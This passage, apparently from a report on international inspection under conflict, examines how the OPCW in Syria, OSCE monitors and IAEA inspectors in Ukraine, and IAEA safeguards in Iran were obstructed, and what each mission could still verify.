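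Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to destroy whatever remained of the chemical weapons programme. In early May 2026 an OPCW team began searching "high-priority undeclared locations" with the government's help. It found dozens of bombs and rockets at several of them and, separately, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

The news site Arab 48 (2026) reported that Syria's delegation to the OPCW had listed 54 bombs similar to those used at Ltamenah in 2017, 25 surface-to-surface munitions similar to those used in eastern Ghouta in 2013, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing it. The delegation also said the authorities had arrested 18 people, including senior officers. The new government has a motive to incriminate the old one, so the comparison with past attacks needs independent confirmation. But OPCW inspectors verified the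 items before Syrian teams moved them to storage, which makes the existence of the weapons much harder to dispute.

The OPCW's suspicions about Syria turned out to be at least partly right, unlike those about Iraq, where governments had treated gaps in the records as proof of weapons that did not exist. But not all of the 100 or so suspected sites in Syria necessarily held weapons. The team started with the places it considered most important, where it would expect to find more than elsewhere.

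In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such work in Syria since 2014, as Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported. If all 42 came from the 79 munitions that Syria's delegation had counted in May, 37 remained. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warned that remaining stocks could fall into the wrong hands, which gives the government its own reason to want inspectors to find them.

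By 24 November, Syria said it had given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents, arranged interviews with witnesses and opened places that inspectors had never been able to enter, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation the same day. She also said that at the beginning of the month a team had found more equipment that was probably for producing or using chemical weapons.

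## Ukraine since 2014: ceasefire monitors and nuclear inspectors on a front line

Two international missions in Ukraine tried to stay near the fighting for years, whereas inspectors in Syria crossed front lines for a few hours at a time. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia and Ukraine, kept unarmed monitors on both sides of the line between Ukrainian troops and Russian-backed separatists from 2014 to 2022. Since September 2022, the IAEA has had a small team at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which lies on the front line.

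### A mandate that needed every member's consent

The OSCE's Permanent Council, where each member has a seat, decides by consensus. On 21 March 2014 it agreed to send a Special Monitoring Mission (OSCE, 2014). Ukraine had asked for the mission and Russia did not object. According to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Adam Kobieracki*, the mission would start with 100 civilian monitors, could add up to 400 more, and had a six-month mandate that the Council could extend if Ukraine asked. Any member, including Russia, could therefore end the mission by refusing an extension.

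The mandate promised monitors safe access throughout Ukraine. It also required them to report any restriction on their movement (Neukirch, 2014), so the mission left an unusually detailed public record of obstruction.

The separatists had no seat in the OSCE, but they and Ukraine accepted its monitoring in the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons. When someone blocked a patrol, the monitoring mission could call a joint centre staffed by Ukrainian and Russian officers. After the Russian officers left in December 2017, the mission kept in daily contact with the Ukrainian side but found security guarantees harder to arrange.

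### The detentions of 2014 and the mine of 2017

On 26 May 2014 the mission lost contact with four monitors from its Donetsk team. Three days later, armed men in the town of Severodonetsk stopped a second team of four monitors and a Ukrainian language assistant, travelling in two vehicles (OSCE, 2014). The Donetsk monitors were freed after 32 days, and the four monitors from the second team were freed two days later. The OSCE's announcement of their release said one of those four was Russian, so coming from the country that backed the separatists did not protect monitors from being detained. The mission stayed in both regions but temporarily reduced its numbers there.

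The mission's first death in an explosion came on 23 April 2017. Six members were driving two armoured vehicles near Pryshyb, in separatist-held territory, on a secondary road that the mission had used before (OSCE's *Spot Report*). The blast hit the second vehicle, killing a paramedic and injuring two other people. A forensic team assembled by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission at the OSCE's request concluded that the mission had not been the target. An anti-tank mine probably caused the explosion. A promise by each side not to attack monitors would have given little protection against a mine intended for other targets.

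After the explosion, the mission sensibly confined its patrols to asphalt and concrete roads. Monitors could no longer reach some villages and weapons stores that were accessible only by dirt road. Equipment also became harder to use, because some drones needed soft ground to land on and some cameras stood in fields.

### Where patrols were blocked

The mission met nearly 700 restrictions in the first half of 2016, 80 percent of them in areas outside government control, according to OSCE's *Restrictions to SMM's freedom of movement and other impediments*. The imbalance had grown by 2020. OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021) records 630 restrictions in separatist-held areas and 22 in government-held areas in the first half of that year. In the second half there were 179 and 11, plus a few between the two sides' positions.

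In Donetsk region in the second half of 2020, the mission was denied access more often in separatist-held areas, even though it ran fewer patrols there. It recorded 83 denials and 861 patrols in those areas, compared with six denials and 1,727 patrols in government-held ones.

Total restrictions fell by about 70 percent between the first and second halves of 2020, mostly for reasons other than better cooperation. Because of the pandemic, the mission had sent many staff home and was making fewer trips to places that were difficult to enter. The separatists also kept one checkpoint closed for the whole of the second half, and the mission met only three restrictions there, down from 108 in the first half. In the separatist-held south of Donetsk region, about 61 percent of patrols still ran into restrictions.

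The pandemic is unlikely to fully explain why the separatists limited crossings. The virus was some reason to do so, and they required negative tests and disinfected the mission's vehicles. But in the first half of 2020 monitors crossed the line on 183 of 184 attempts in Luhansk region and on only 144 of 313 in Donetsk region. Fighters at checkpoints also cited orders from superiors, exercises, mine clearance and "security reasons". Twice in late 2021 they gave the mission's own safety as the reason for turning it back. South Sudan's army had used concern for travellers' safety in much the same way.

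Monitors were sometimes obstructed after they had arrived. Nine times in the second half of 2020, people in separatist-held areas declined to give the mission information, usually about civilian casualties. Five of these cases involved medical staff, who said they needed permission from those in control. At one weapons store a guard demanded a signed document, and at another the gate was locked and unattended.

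The border with Russia was especially important because weapons and fighters could enter there without crossing Ukrainian lines. In Luhansk region, separatists refused access on 32 of 55 visits to border areas. They also would not give the security assurances the mission needed to open patrol bases nearby, so monitors spent much of the daylight driving. The mission acknowledged that its border observations did not amount to comprehensive and independent monitoring.

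In October 2021, separatist forces, which the mission referred to by the neutral term "armed formations", blocked patrols at several places in Luhansk region and twice in Donetsk region. The OSCE said the restrictions were "effectively preventing" the mission's operations.

### Cameras, drones and satellites in place of patrols

Cameras let the mission watch for ceasefire violations day and night. By late 2020 it had 27 cameras at 23 locations. Nineteen were on the government side, four were between the two sides, and only four were in separatist-held areas, where those in control refused to help install more. This limited what the mission could see from the separatist side, although a camera near the line could record explosions on both sides.

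Cameras also needed people to maintain them. In June 2020, gunfire damaged one near Petrivske, where both sides had agreed to pull back their forces. The mission could not replace the camera without security guarantees, and it was still out of service at the end of the year. Elsewhere, technicians had to wait for mines to be cleared before crossing soft ground to reach the equipment.

The mission used drones to watch areas its patrols could not reach. It made 1,603 drone flights in the second half of 2020, including 141 by its long-range model, the only one that could watch a distant area for hours at night. It sent that model to the Russian border 32 times, all but once after dark.

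Drones use GPS signals to navigate, and a stronger radio signal on the same frequency can drown them out. In those six months, the mission detected interference that it attributed to jamming or probable jamming on about 70 percent of its long-range drone flights and about 14 percent of its smaller drones' flights. By spring 2021 the interference was also affecting long-range drones during take-off and landing near their base. The mission could not tell which side was responsible, because a jammer might be many kilometres away, in either side's territory. When a checkpoint turned back a patrol, monitors could record which checkpoint it was and the reason given, so jamming was a safer way to obstruct the mission.

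People also shot at the drones. The mission counted nine such incidents in government-held areas and eight in separatist-held ones. An incident's location does not prove who fired, since some shots came from several kilometres away. The smallest drones had a range of only five kilometres, so their operators had to stand close to the places they were watching. The mission had told both sides about the flights and received security guarantees, but neither side would take responsibility for the shooting.

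Satellite images, some of which came from the European Union's satellite centre, were the hardest of these sources to block because satellites did not have to pass checkpoints. But cloud, trees and nets could hide equipment on the ground, and an image of a howitzer in a field did not show whether it had fired the night before. To detect firing, the mission still needed a camera, a drone or a patrol close enough to hear the explosion.

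Remote monitoring made the mission less dependent on getting through checkpoints, but the mission still relied on the two sides for mine clearance, repairs and a promise not to shoot. Monitors also still had to talk to doctors or families to learn how someone had been hurt.

### The mission's closure and its imprisoned staff

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the mission evacuated its international staff. On 31 March the Permanent Council could not extend the mission because Russia refused to join the consensus. Zbigniew Rau, the Polish foreign minister who chaired the OSCE, announced on 28 April that Russia's position had left "no choice" but to close the mission (OSCE, 2022).

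Many of the mission's local staff had no other country to go home to. In April 2022 Russian-backed forces detained three Ukrainian employees: Vadym Golda, Maksym Petrov and Dmytro Shabanov. A court in occupied Luhansk sentenced Petrov and Shabanov to 13 years for treason that September, after closed trials. In July 2024 a court in occupied Donetsk sentenced Golda, a security assistant, to 14 years for espionage, according to The Moscow Times. The court also confiscated 43 of the mission's armoured vehicles.

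Russian prosecutors said Golda had collected information on industrial sites for a foreign intelligence service, and that missiles later hit those sites. Iraq made a similar complaint about UNSCOM that evidence eventually supported, but no comparably strong evidence against the three men has become public. The OSCE says they still have legal protection for their work and calls their detention illegal. A monitor's ordinary notes can look like intelligence to a hostile prosecutor, so employees whom a mission leaves behind need protection that outlasts its mandate. Participants in the Stimson Center workshop also warned that local staff face particular risks after an investigation ends.

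Russia moved Shabanov and Petrov to prisons in its Omsk and Chelyabinsk regions in 2025. On 9 November 2026, Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had also moved Golda, to a medical prison in Tambov region, but The Kyiv Independent (2026) could not immediately verify this. The Insider (2026) reports that the prison treats inmates with tuberculosis or addictions, and that Golda's relatives say he has neither. He last contacted them on 15 October.

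Three days after the minister's statement, France, Germany and Britain demanded the men's release. They pointed out, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia's unlawful detention of former OSCE officials* (2026), that Russia had agreed to the mission. The OSCE wants its representatives and the Red Cross to be able to visit the men. Nobody independent has confirmed their health or the conditions of their detention.

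### Getting inspectors to Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Ukraine owns the plant, and its safeguards agreement still covers the nuclear material there, but Russia controls entry. The IAEA therefore needed both countries' cooperation to visit. The visit was urgent because shelling was damaging the site and the agency had more than once lost the data link from its surveillance cameras.

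Ukraine and Russia first disagreed about the inspectors' route to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Ukraine insisted that they travel through territory it controlled, because arriving through Russia might suggest that the plant was Russian. Russia wanted them to come from its side, but according to the French presidency, Vladimir Putin dropped that demand in August 2022 after a call with Emmanuel Macron.

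The IAEA's Rafael Grossi led the first team across the front line on 1 September. Fighting held up the convoy for several hours. Ukraine accused Russia of shelling the agreed route, while Russia said Ukrainian commandos had landed near the plant that morning to seize it. Grossi went ahead despite hearing gunfire, and left some of the team behind to begin a permanent presence.

The IAEA has to repeat the crossing every few weeks to relieve these inspectors. As with the OPCW's convoy to Kafr Zita, both armies must know the route and timing in advance. In early 2023 a rotation was almost a month late, and the team at the plant had to stay until its replacements could get through. The inspectors therefore depend on safety assurances to leave as well as to arrive.

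On 10 December 2024, during another rotation, a drone hit an IAEA vehicle on the road to the plant, badly damaging it but hurting nobody. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, blamed Russia, Russian officials blamed Ukraine, and Grossi condemned the attack without naming a culprit. Permission from both governments had not guaranteed safe passage, whether the drone's operator was acting on orders or had failed to recognise the vehicle.

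The IAEA called off a staff rotation in February 2025 because of fighting nearby, although both sides had agreed to the arrangements. Each side again blamed the other. At the start of March, a new team reached the plant through Russian-held territory for the first time. Ukraine protested that Russia had blocked the usual route to force the change and that the journey violated Ukrainian sovereignty. Russian officials said their route was safer. The IAEA got its staff in and out, but only through a concession that Ukraine had resisted since 2022. An occupying power can influence how inspectors travel if it is able to make other routes too dangerous.

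### What the inspectors could see inside

The resident team walks through the plant, checks its safety systems and reports explosions nearby. But the Russian managers have kept inspectors out of parts of the turbine halls and have often made them wait for permission to enter other areas. Since February 2024 the managers have also barred workers who remained on contract with Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear company and the plant's legal operator, so inspectors can no longer talk to those workers on site.

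A 2023 dispute over the plant's roofs shows how such delays make inspections less useful. In early July Zelensky said that Russian troops had put objects resembling explosives on the roofs of two reactor units. The IAEA asked for access, but its experts did not get onto those roofs until 3 August, when they found no explosives. Their finding was reliable for that day, but someone could have removed any such objects during the previous month.

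The team was much more useful when it could reach a site quickly. On 7 April 2024, drones struck the plant, and one hit the dome of a reactor building. IAEA experts examined the damage the same day and confirmed that drones had exploded there. Inspectors sent from Vienna would have arrived days later, giving the Russian managers time to clean up. The team did not say who had launched the drones. Russia accused Ukraine, which denied it.

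### Local ceasefires for the power lines

The plant's six reactors have stopped producing electricity, but the fuel in them and in the storage pools still gives off heat, so pumps must keep cooling water moving. They need power from outside. The plant had ten external power lines before the war, according to IAEA's *Update 343* (2026). If the last line fails, the plant has to rely on diesel generators.

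On 23 September 2025 an attack cut the only remaining power line to the plant, which went without external power for about four weeks. In October the IAEA persuaded both armies to stop fighting around the damaged section while workers repaired it, according to the Arms Control Association. In this and later local ceasefires, the two sides agreed on a place and a period, crews cleared mines, and technicians then repaired the line. In November 2025 the mine clearance began a day before the expected repairs.

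The repairs did not last. Ukrainian technicians reconnected the backup line in January 2026 under another ceasefire, but military activity reportedly cut it again on 10 February. The line returned to service on 5 March after a fifth ceasefire. On 24 March the plant lost its main line, which was damaged where it crosses the Dnipro, the river that forms the front line there (IAEA's *Update 346*, 2026). A sixth ceasefire began on 5 June, according to Business Recorder's *IAEA brokers local ceasefire to help repair power line* (2026).

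By late November the IAEA was negotiating a ninth local ceasefire at the Zaporizhzhia plant. The plant had lost all external power on the 25th, for the 28th time in the war. Fakty ICTV (2026) quotes a Ukrainian deputy energy minister as saying that 17 of those losses occurred in 2026. Four of the plant's 19 diesel generators started automatically, and operators then shut two down to save fuel. Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026) says the IAEA expected the fuel reserves to last more than ten days with two generators running. The managers also turned off the heating, although the temperature had fallen to freezing.

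The two sides gave different accounts of the failure. Energoatom said Russian shelling had cut the line 13 kilometres from a substation, according to UNN's *IAEA is negotiating a ninth truce at the Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026). The plant's Russian operator said only that protective equipment had disconnected it (VietNamNet, 2026). Nuclear Engineering International's *ZNPP power restoration continues* (2026) reports that the Russian side blamed Ukrainian fire when the same line failed in February. In November, as in February, the IAEA wrote that the line had failed "reportedly" because of military activity. The IAEA gave the time of the failure as 05:28 and Energoatom as 04:28, which matches the difference between Moscow and Kyiv time.

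These truces suggest that warring armies can keep a promise when it is narrow enough. Each covered a small area for a limited time, and both sides had a strong interest in avoiding a nuclear accident. A promise of safe travel for inspectors is harder to keep because the inspectors must cross the front line repeatedly, and one side may gain from making the other's route look unsafe.

### What staying achieved, and what it cost

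Unlike visiting inspectors, the OSCE's monitors could compare a street or a weapons store with how it had looked the week before, and they could often reach shelling sites before witnesses had left. At Zaporizhzhia, the resident team can report a power failure within hours and check whether the generators are working. It has also been able to test claims by the Ukrainian and Russian governments that nobody outside the two countries could otherwise have checked.

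The resident team's role in the ceasefires is harder to judge. Grossi negotiated them with the two governments, and in January 2026 the IAEA sent a team from Vienna for the repair, so the agency might have managed without anyone living at the plant. But its daily reports gave both sides a common source of information on the plant's cooling and power supply, which probably made it easier to agree that a repair was urgent.

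The OSCE's monitors recorded ceasefire violations for eight years but could not prevent the 2022 invasion. The IAEA's presence did not stop the attacks around Zaporizhzhia. Report says there were 143 air raid alerts there in the week before Grossi's November appeal.

IAEA inspectors have repeatedly crossed a front line and spent long periods at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant while it was under fire. Their dependence on Russia is a less visible problem. They need Russian permission to enter rooms at the plant and Russian cooperation to leave, so the agency has reason to avoid a break with Moscow. This may be one reason it rarely says who attacked the plant. But it also has no mandate to assign blame and often lacks the evidence to do so, so its silence does not prove that Russia has influenced its reports. Evaluators embedded at AI companies also work on the host's premises and face a milder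 version of the same difficulty.

Ukraine has reason to worry that a long international presence could make Russian control look normal. Energoatom argues that only the plant's return to full Ukrainian control can guarantee its safety. Grossi, by contrast, said in November 2025 that Russia and Ukraine would have to cooperate over the plant even after a peace agreement, whichever side of the line it was on, according to Deutschlandfunk's *IAEA fordert "Sonderstatus" für AKW Saporischschja* (2025).

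## Iran since 2021: inspection cut back and then stopped by war

The IAEA has kept inspectors inside the Zaporizhzhia plant even under fire, but it withdrew its inspectors from Iran after Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites there in June 2025. Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites since. It had been closing parts of its programme to inspectors for more than four years, so the agency lacked important information even before the bombing.

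### What the 2015 deal let inspectors see

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, already let the IAEA account for nuclear material at declared sites. From January 2016 Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, so inspectors could ask to visit places it had not declared. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, it had to supply the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. The older version let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

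The deal also covered equipment that ordinary safeguards do not. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin tube called a rotor, and some designs join sections of rotor with flexible rings called bellows. The IAEA continuously monitored the machines that made rotors and bellows. It also tracked uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment, and had instruments in place to measure enrichment levels as the plants ran. Iran would therefore have had trouble supplying a secret enrichment plant from its known workshops and mines. It would probably have needed a second set of workshops and mines, which inspectors would have had some chance of finding.

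Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. Exactly a year later, Iran began to drop its commitments one at a time.

### What each reduction cost

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran ended visits under the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA has since been unable to give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material. Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, so the IAEA received no early designs for the reactors Iran later announced. The IAEA maintains that Iran had no right to drop this rule on its own.

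Inspectors also lost access to the centrifuge workshops, but for a time the cameras there kept running. Iran held the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* recounts that Western governments dropped a planned resolution against Iran at the IAEA in September 2021 after Iran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring. Inspectors could then service the cameras and change the memory cards. The cards stayed in Iran under seal, which preserved the recordings but let Iran decide whether the IAEA could ever use them.

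In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran was making, and about its heavy water and ore concentrate. The IAEA says it will not be able to restore that knowledge. Inspectors can count the centrifuges they find in a hall, but they cannot reconstruct how many left the workshops during the unmonitored period.

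Iran then reduced the inspection team's expertise by using its right to object to inspectors, which it exercised in 2023 against several of the agency's most experienced people. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi* reported a year later that the exclusion of enrichment experts was still in dispute. In August 2025 Iran removed two more inspectors because they had taken pages describing the inside of the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna that May. The IAEA regretted the mistake and had returned the pages within two weeks, but it called the removals unjustified. The agency still had 122 inspectors approved for Iran, so it mainly lost experience, which matters because inspectors who have visited the same hall for years are more likely to notice changes such as a rearranged pipe.

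Inspectors continued to visit the declared enrichment plants, which together held more than 20,000 centrifuges. They were at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and at the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. They could therefore account well for Iran's uranium and installed centrifuges, but poorly for any centrifuges it had built and stored elsewhere.

### June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed for years to explain uranium particles that inspectors had found at places it had never declared.

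The same day, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. It said the design information was ready for inspectors to examine at the plant. The IAEA asked to go the next day, and Iran agreed.

Israel attacked on the morning of 13 June, and the IAEA cancelled the visit, which would at least have shown inspectors where the plant was. More than a year later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, whether it contained uranium, or whether it was working. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had been "subjected to" attack, but the agency could not check this either.

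Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA on 13 June that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran must declare any material it moved out of a safeguarded site. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records the exchange but mentions no such declaration from Iran.

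The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, striking three nuclear sites, and the fighting ended two days later. With Iran's agreement, the IAEA had stopped its field work when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation, according to UN News (2025), and the president signed the law on 2 July. Under the law, cooperation would resume only when Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. This gave Iranian officials a reason to keep inspectors out after the bombing had stopped.

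### The Cairo arrangement

Over the summer, Iran proposed that the IAEA request inspections of undamaged sites case by case. For damaged sites, Iran would first submit a report and then negotiate access. The IAEA insisted that any new procedure comply with the existing safeguards agreement, which already obliged Iran to admit inspectors.

Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. The text is not public. Grossi said the next day that it covered every nuclear facility in Iran, including the bombed ones, on which Iran would have to report. Araghchi said that it "does not create access" and that the two sides would negotiate access later, according to AFP's *New cooperation framework with Iran to cover 'all facilities'* (2025). Both could be right, because the arrangement set out procedures for inspections but no date for inspecting any bombed site.

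In September 2025, the IAEA gave notice of visits to several undamaged sites in Tehran and Isfahan, but Iran at first let inspectors work at only one, a research reactor in Tehran, according to the November edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By late February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. It did not report on the bombed sites or give inspectors access to them.

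### How the sanctions returned without a veto

The Cairo arrangement was in trouble within three weeks because UN sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China, both on good terms with Iran, would almost certainly have vetoed a new sanctions resolution in the Security Council. The negotiators of the 2015 deal had foreseen this problem and reversed the usual procedure, so that sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

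Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, any participant could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep it. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions. If it did not, its earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force automatically. Britain and France each had a veto, so either could block the resolution and end the relief, but no member could use a veto to preserve it.

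Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August, citing Iran's violations of the deal. They offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September a draft resolution to keep the relief won only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. Six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 then took effect again. They included a demand that Iran suspend all enrichment, which the IAEA was to verify.

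Iran had already said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement in response to the return of UN sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On 20 November, after the IAEA's Board passed another resolution demanding access, Iran formally ended the arrangement. Russia and China do not recognise the sanctions' return, which makes enforcement patchy. The procedure for restoring sanctions prevented a veto from blocking them, but it could be used only once, and it left the IAEA with more to verify and less access.

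### The war of 2026 and the June memorandum

In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran wrote that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while it remained under threat. Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. He attended talks between American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, anticipated technical discussions in Vienna the following week.

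The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time. It used commercial satellite images to identify damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power station. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1 June for three days. They saw none of the other undamaged sites they had visited over the winter.

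In mid-June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that was meant to lead to 60 days of talks. US Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return, but Iranian officials denied it, according to Defense One's *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026). On 24 June a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said Iran had no plans to admit them. Iranian officials indicated that the key sites would stay closed until the two countries had a final deal and the United States had lifted its sanctions. Two days later Grossi said the memorandum required inspections (Reuters, 2026). Much as in the disagreement over Cairo, each side had announced the version of the bargain it preferred.

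The final deal never came. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says the United States broke the memorandum after three weeks by resuming its attacks. Between June and the agency's next quarterly report, Iran gave inspectors no access.

On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The IAEA's statute had required the referral since the non-compliance finding of June 2025, but the Board had put it off at successive meetings to give Iran time (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The referral imposes no sanctions by itself. New sanctions would need an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

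Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA urged Iran to consider "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return to the other sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Six days later, at a Board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

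### What happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, as roughly the amount needed for one bomb when it is in highly enriched uranium. At 60 percent, the stock contains enough for about ten:

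440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

The IAEA had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms and estimated only the other 8, which contained less than a fifth of the uranium-235 that it counts as one bomb's worth. It started with the stocks inspectors had verified on 17 May, added what Iran had reported and what inspectors had checked up to 12 June, and estimated the rest from how the plants had been running.

The IAEA can no longer say how much of the uranium stock exists, in what form, or where. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the same 440.9 kilograms a year later because the agency has no newer figure. Libnanews (2026) rightly describes this as a historical stock rather than a current inventory. The bombs may have destroyed or buried some of the uranium, and Iran may have moved some under the "special measures" in Araghchi's letter. The agency normally aims to detect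 the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months.

Some evidence is available from outside the country, as in North Korea. Iran had stored some of its 60 percent uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and the IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain there. Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. They did not show what the vehicles carried, and the cylinders that hold this uranium are small enough to fit in a car. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to rebuild any of the damaged plants. This is some reassurance about the known plants, but it does not rule out work at a site nobody has identified.

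The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says Iran's stock of enriched uranium probably survived the strikes of June 2025. *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from FDD, a Washington institute that favours more pressure on Iran, says Iran is not believed to have recovered the uranium from the bombed sites. If both are right, the uranium is mostly intact and underground. Inspectors have confirmed neither claim, and the IAEA's inability to rule out diversion is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

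To rebuild the account, inspectors would first need a special report from Iran on how much enriched uranium remains and where it is. They would also need updated design information for the bombed plants. Grossi said in June 2026 that the inspectors' first task on site would be to check whether the IAEA's seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Wherever a seal was broken or missing, they would have to find each cylinder, weigh it and measure its enrichment.

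Burst or buried cylinders would be the hardest to account for. Suppose Iran showed inspectors 380 kilograms and said the bombing had destroyed the other 60.9. The missing uranium would contain more than 36 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than enough for one bomb. Inspectors could look for contamination where the cylinders had stood, but they would struggle to measure how much had escaped, so they might not be able to tell a real loss from a concealed removal.

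Accounting for all of Iran's uranium would not show how many centrifuges it has. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told reporters in June 2026 that Iran had been able to make more centrifuges than it installed at Natanz and Fordow, and that there was a real risk it had moved some to an undeclared site. Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 percent takes far fewer centrifuges than producing the 60 percent uranium, so even a small hidden plant would matter. To search for one, inspectors would need centrifuge production records and the wider access that the Additional Protocol allows. The IAEA would also need money, since its members were €250 million behind on their contributions in June 2026.

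Governments meanwhile have to rely on their own intelligence. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that this leaves negotiators without agreed facts to start from. For example, a deal to remove or dilute the 60 percent uranium would require both sides to agree on how much there is.

### Iran's reasons and the IAEA's replies

Iran's simplest argument is that the bombed sites are dangerous. Araghchi said in November 2025 that they contained unexploded bombs and might be radioactive, and that the United States had threatened to attack anyone who went near them, according to AFP's *Iran says new framework needed to access bombed nuclear sites* (2025). The first two dangers are plausible but manageable with time and bomb-disposal teams. By September 2026 the IAEA was saying that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevented its inspectors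 from returning, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), a statement on behalf of the four Western governments. That assessment does not cover the danger of another air strike.

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) based a legal argument on the danger. He argued that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to carry them out, and that the IAEA had been the first to stop inspecting. He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one on obligations that have become impossible to perform and the other on fundamental changes of circumstance. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances, though it has offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns.

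Najafi's argument is fairly strong for a collapsed enrichment hall during a bombing campaign. It is much weaker for undamaged sites, and for the special report, which Iranian officials could write without letting anyone in. Iran's own conduct also counts against the argument, because access in wartime was evidently possible when a government Iran depends on wanted it. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site on four dates in March and April 2026, yet inspectors worked there in June and September. FDD says Iran permits those visits because Russia, which built the reactor, insists on them.

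Iran's fear of how others would use the findings is harder to answer. On 15 November 2026 Gharibabadi said the IAEA's request was probably intended to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, adds that Tehran expects the United States to see inspectors' information and fears Washington could use it to choose new targets. The concern is reasonable, particularly after the espionage through UNSCOM in Iraq. An attacker could use an accurate report on the uranium to learn which stores had survived. The IAEA offered in February to examine the Isfahan plant's design documents in Tehran instead of at the site, which would reduce the risk to inspectors but not the risk that the plant's location would leak. Secrecy also benefits Iran because uncertainty about the uranium gives it something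 to bargain with.

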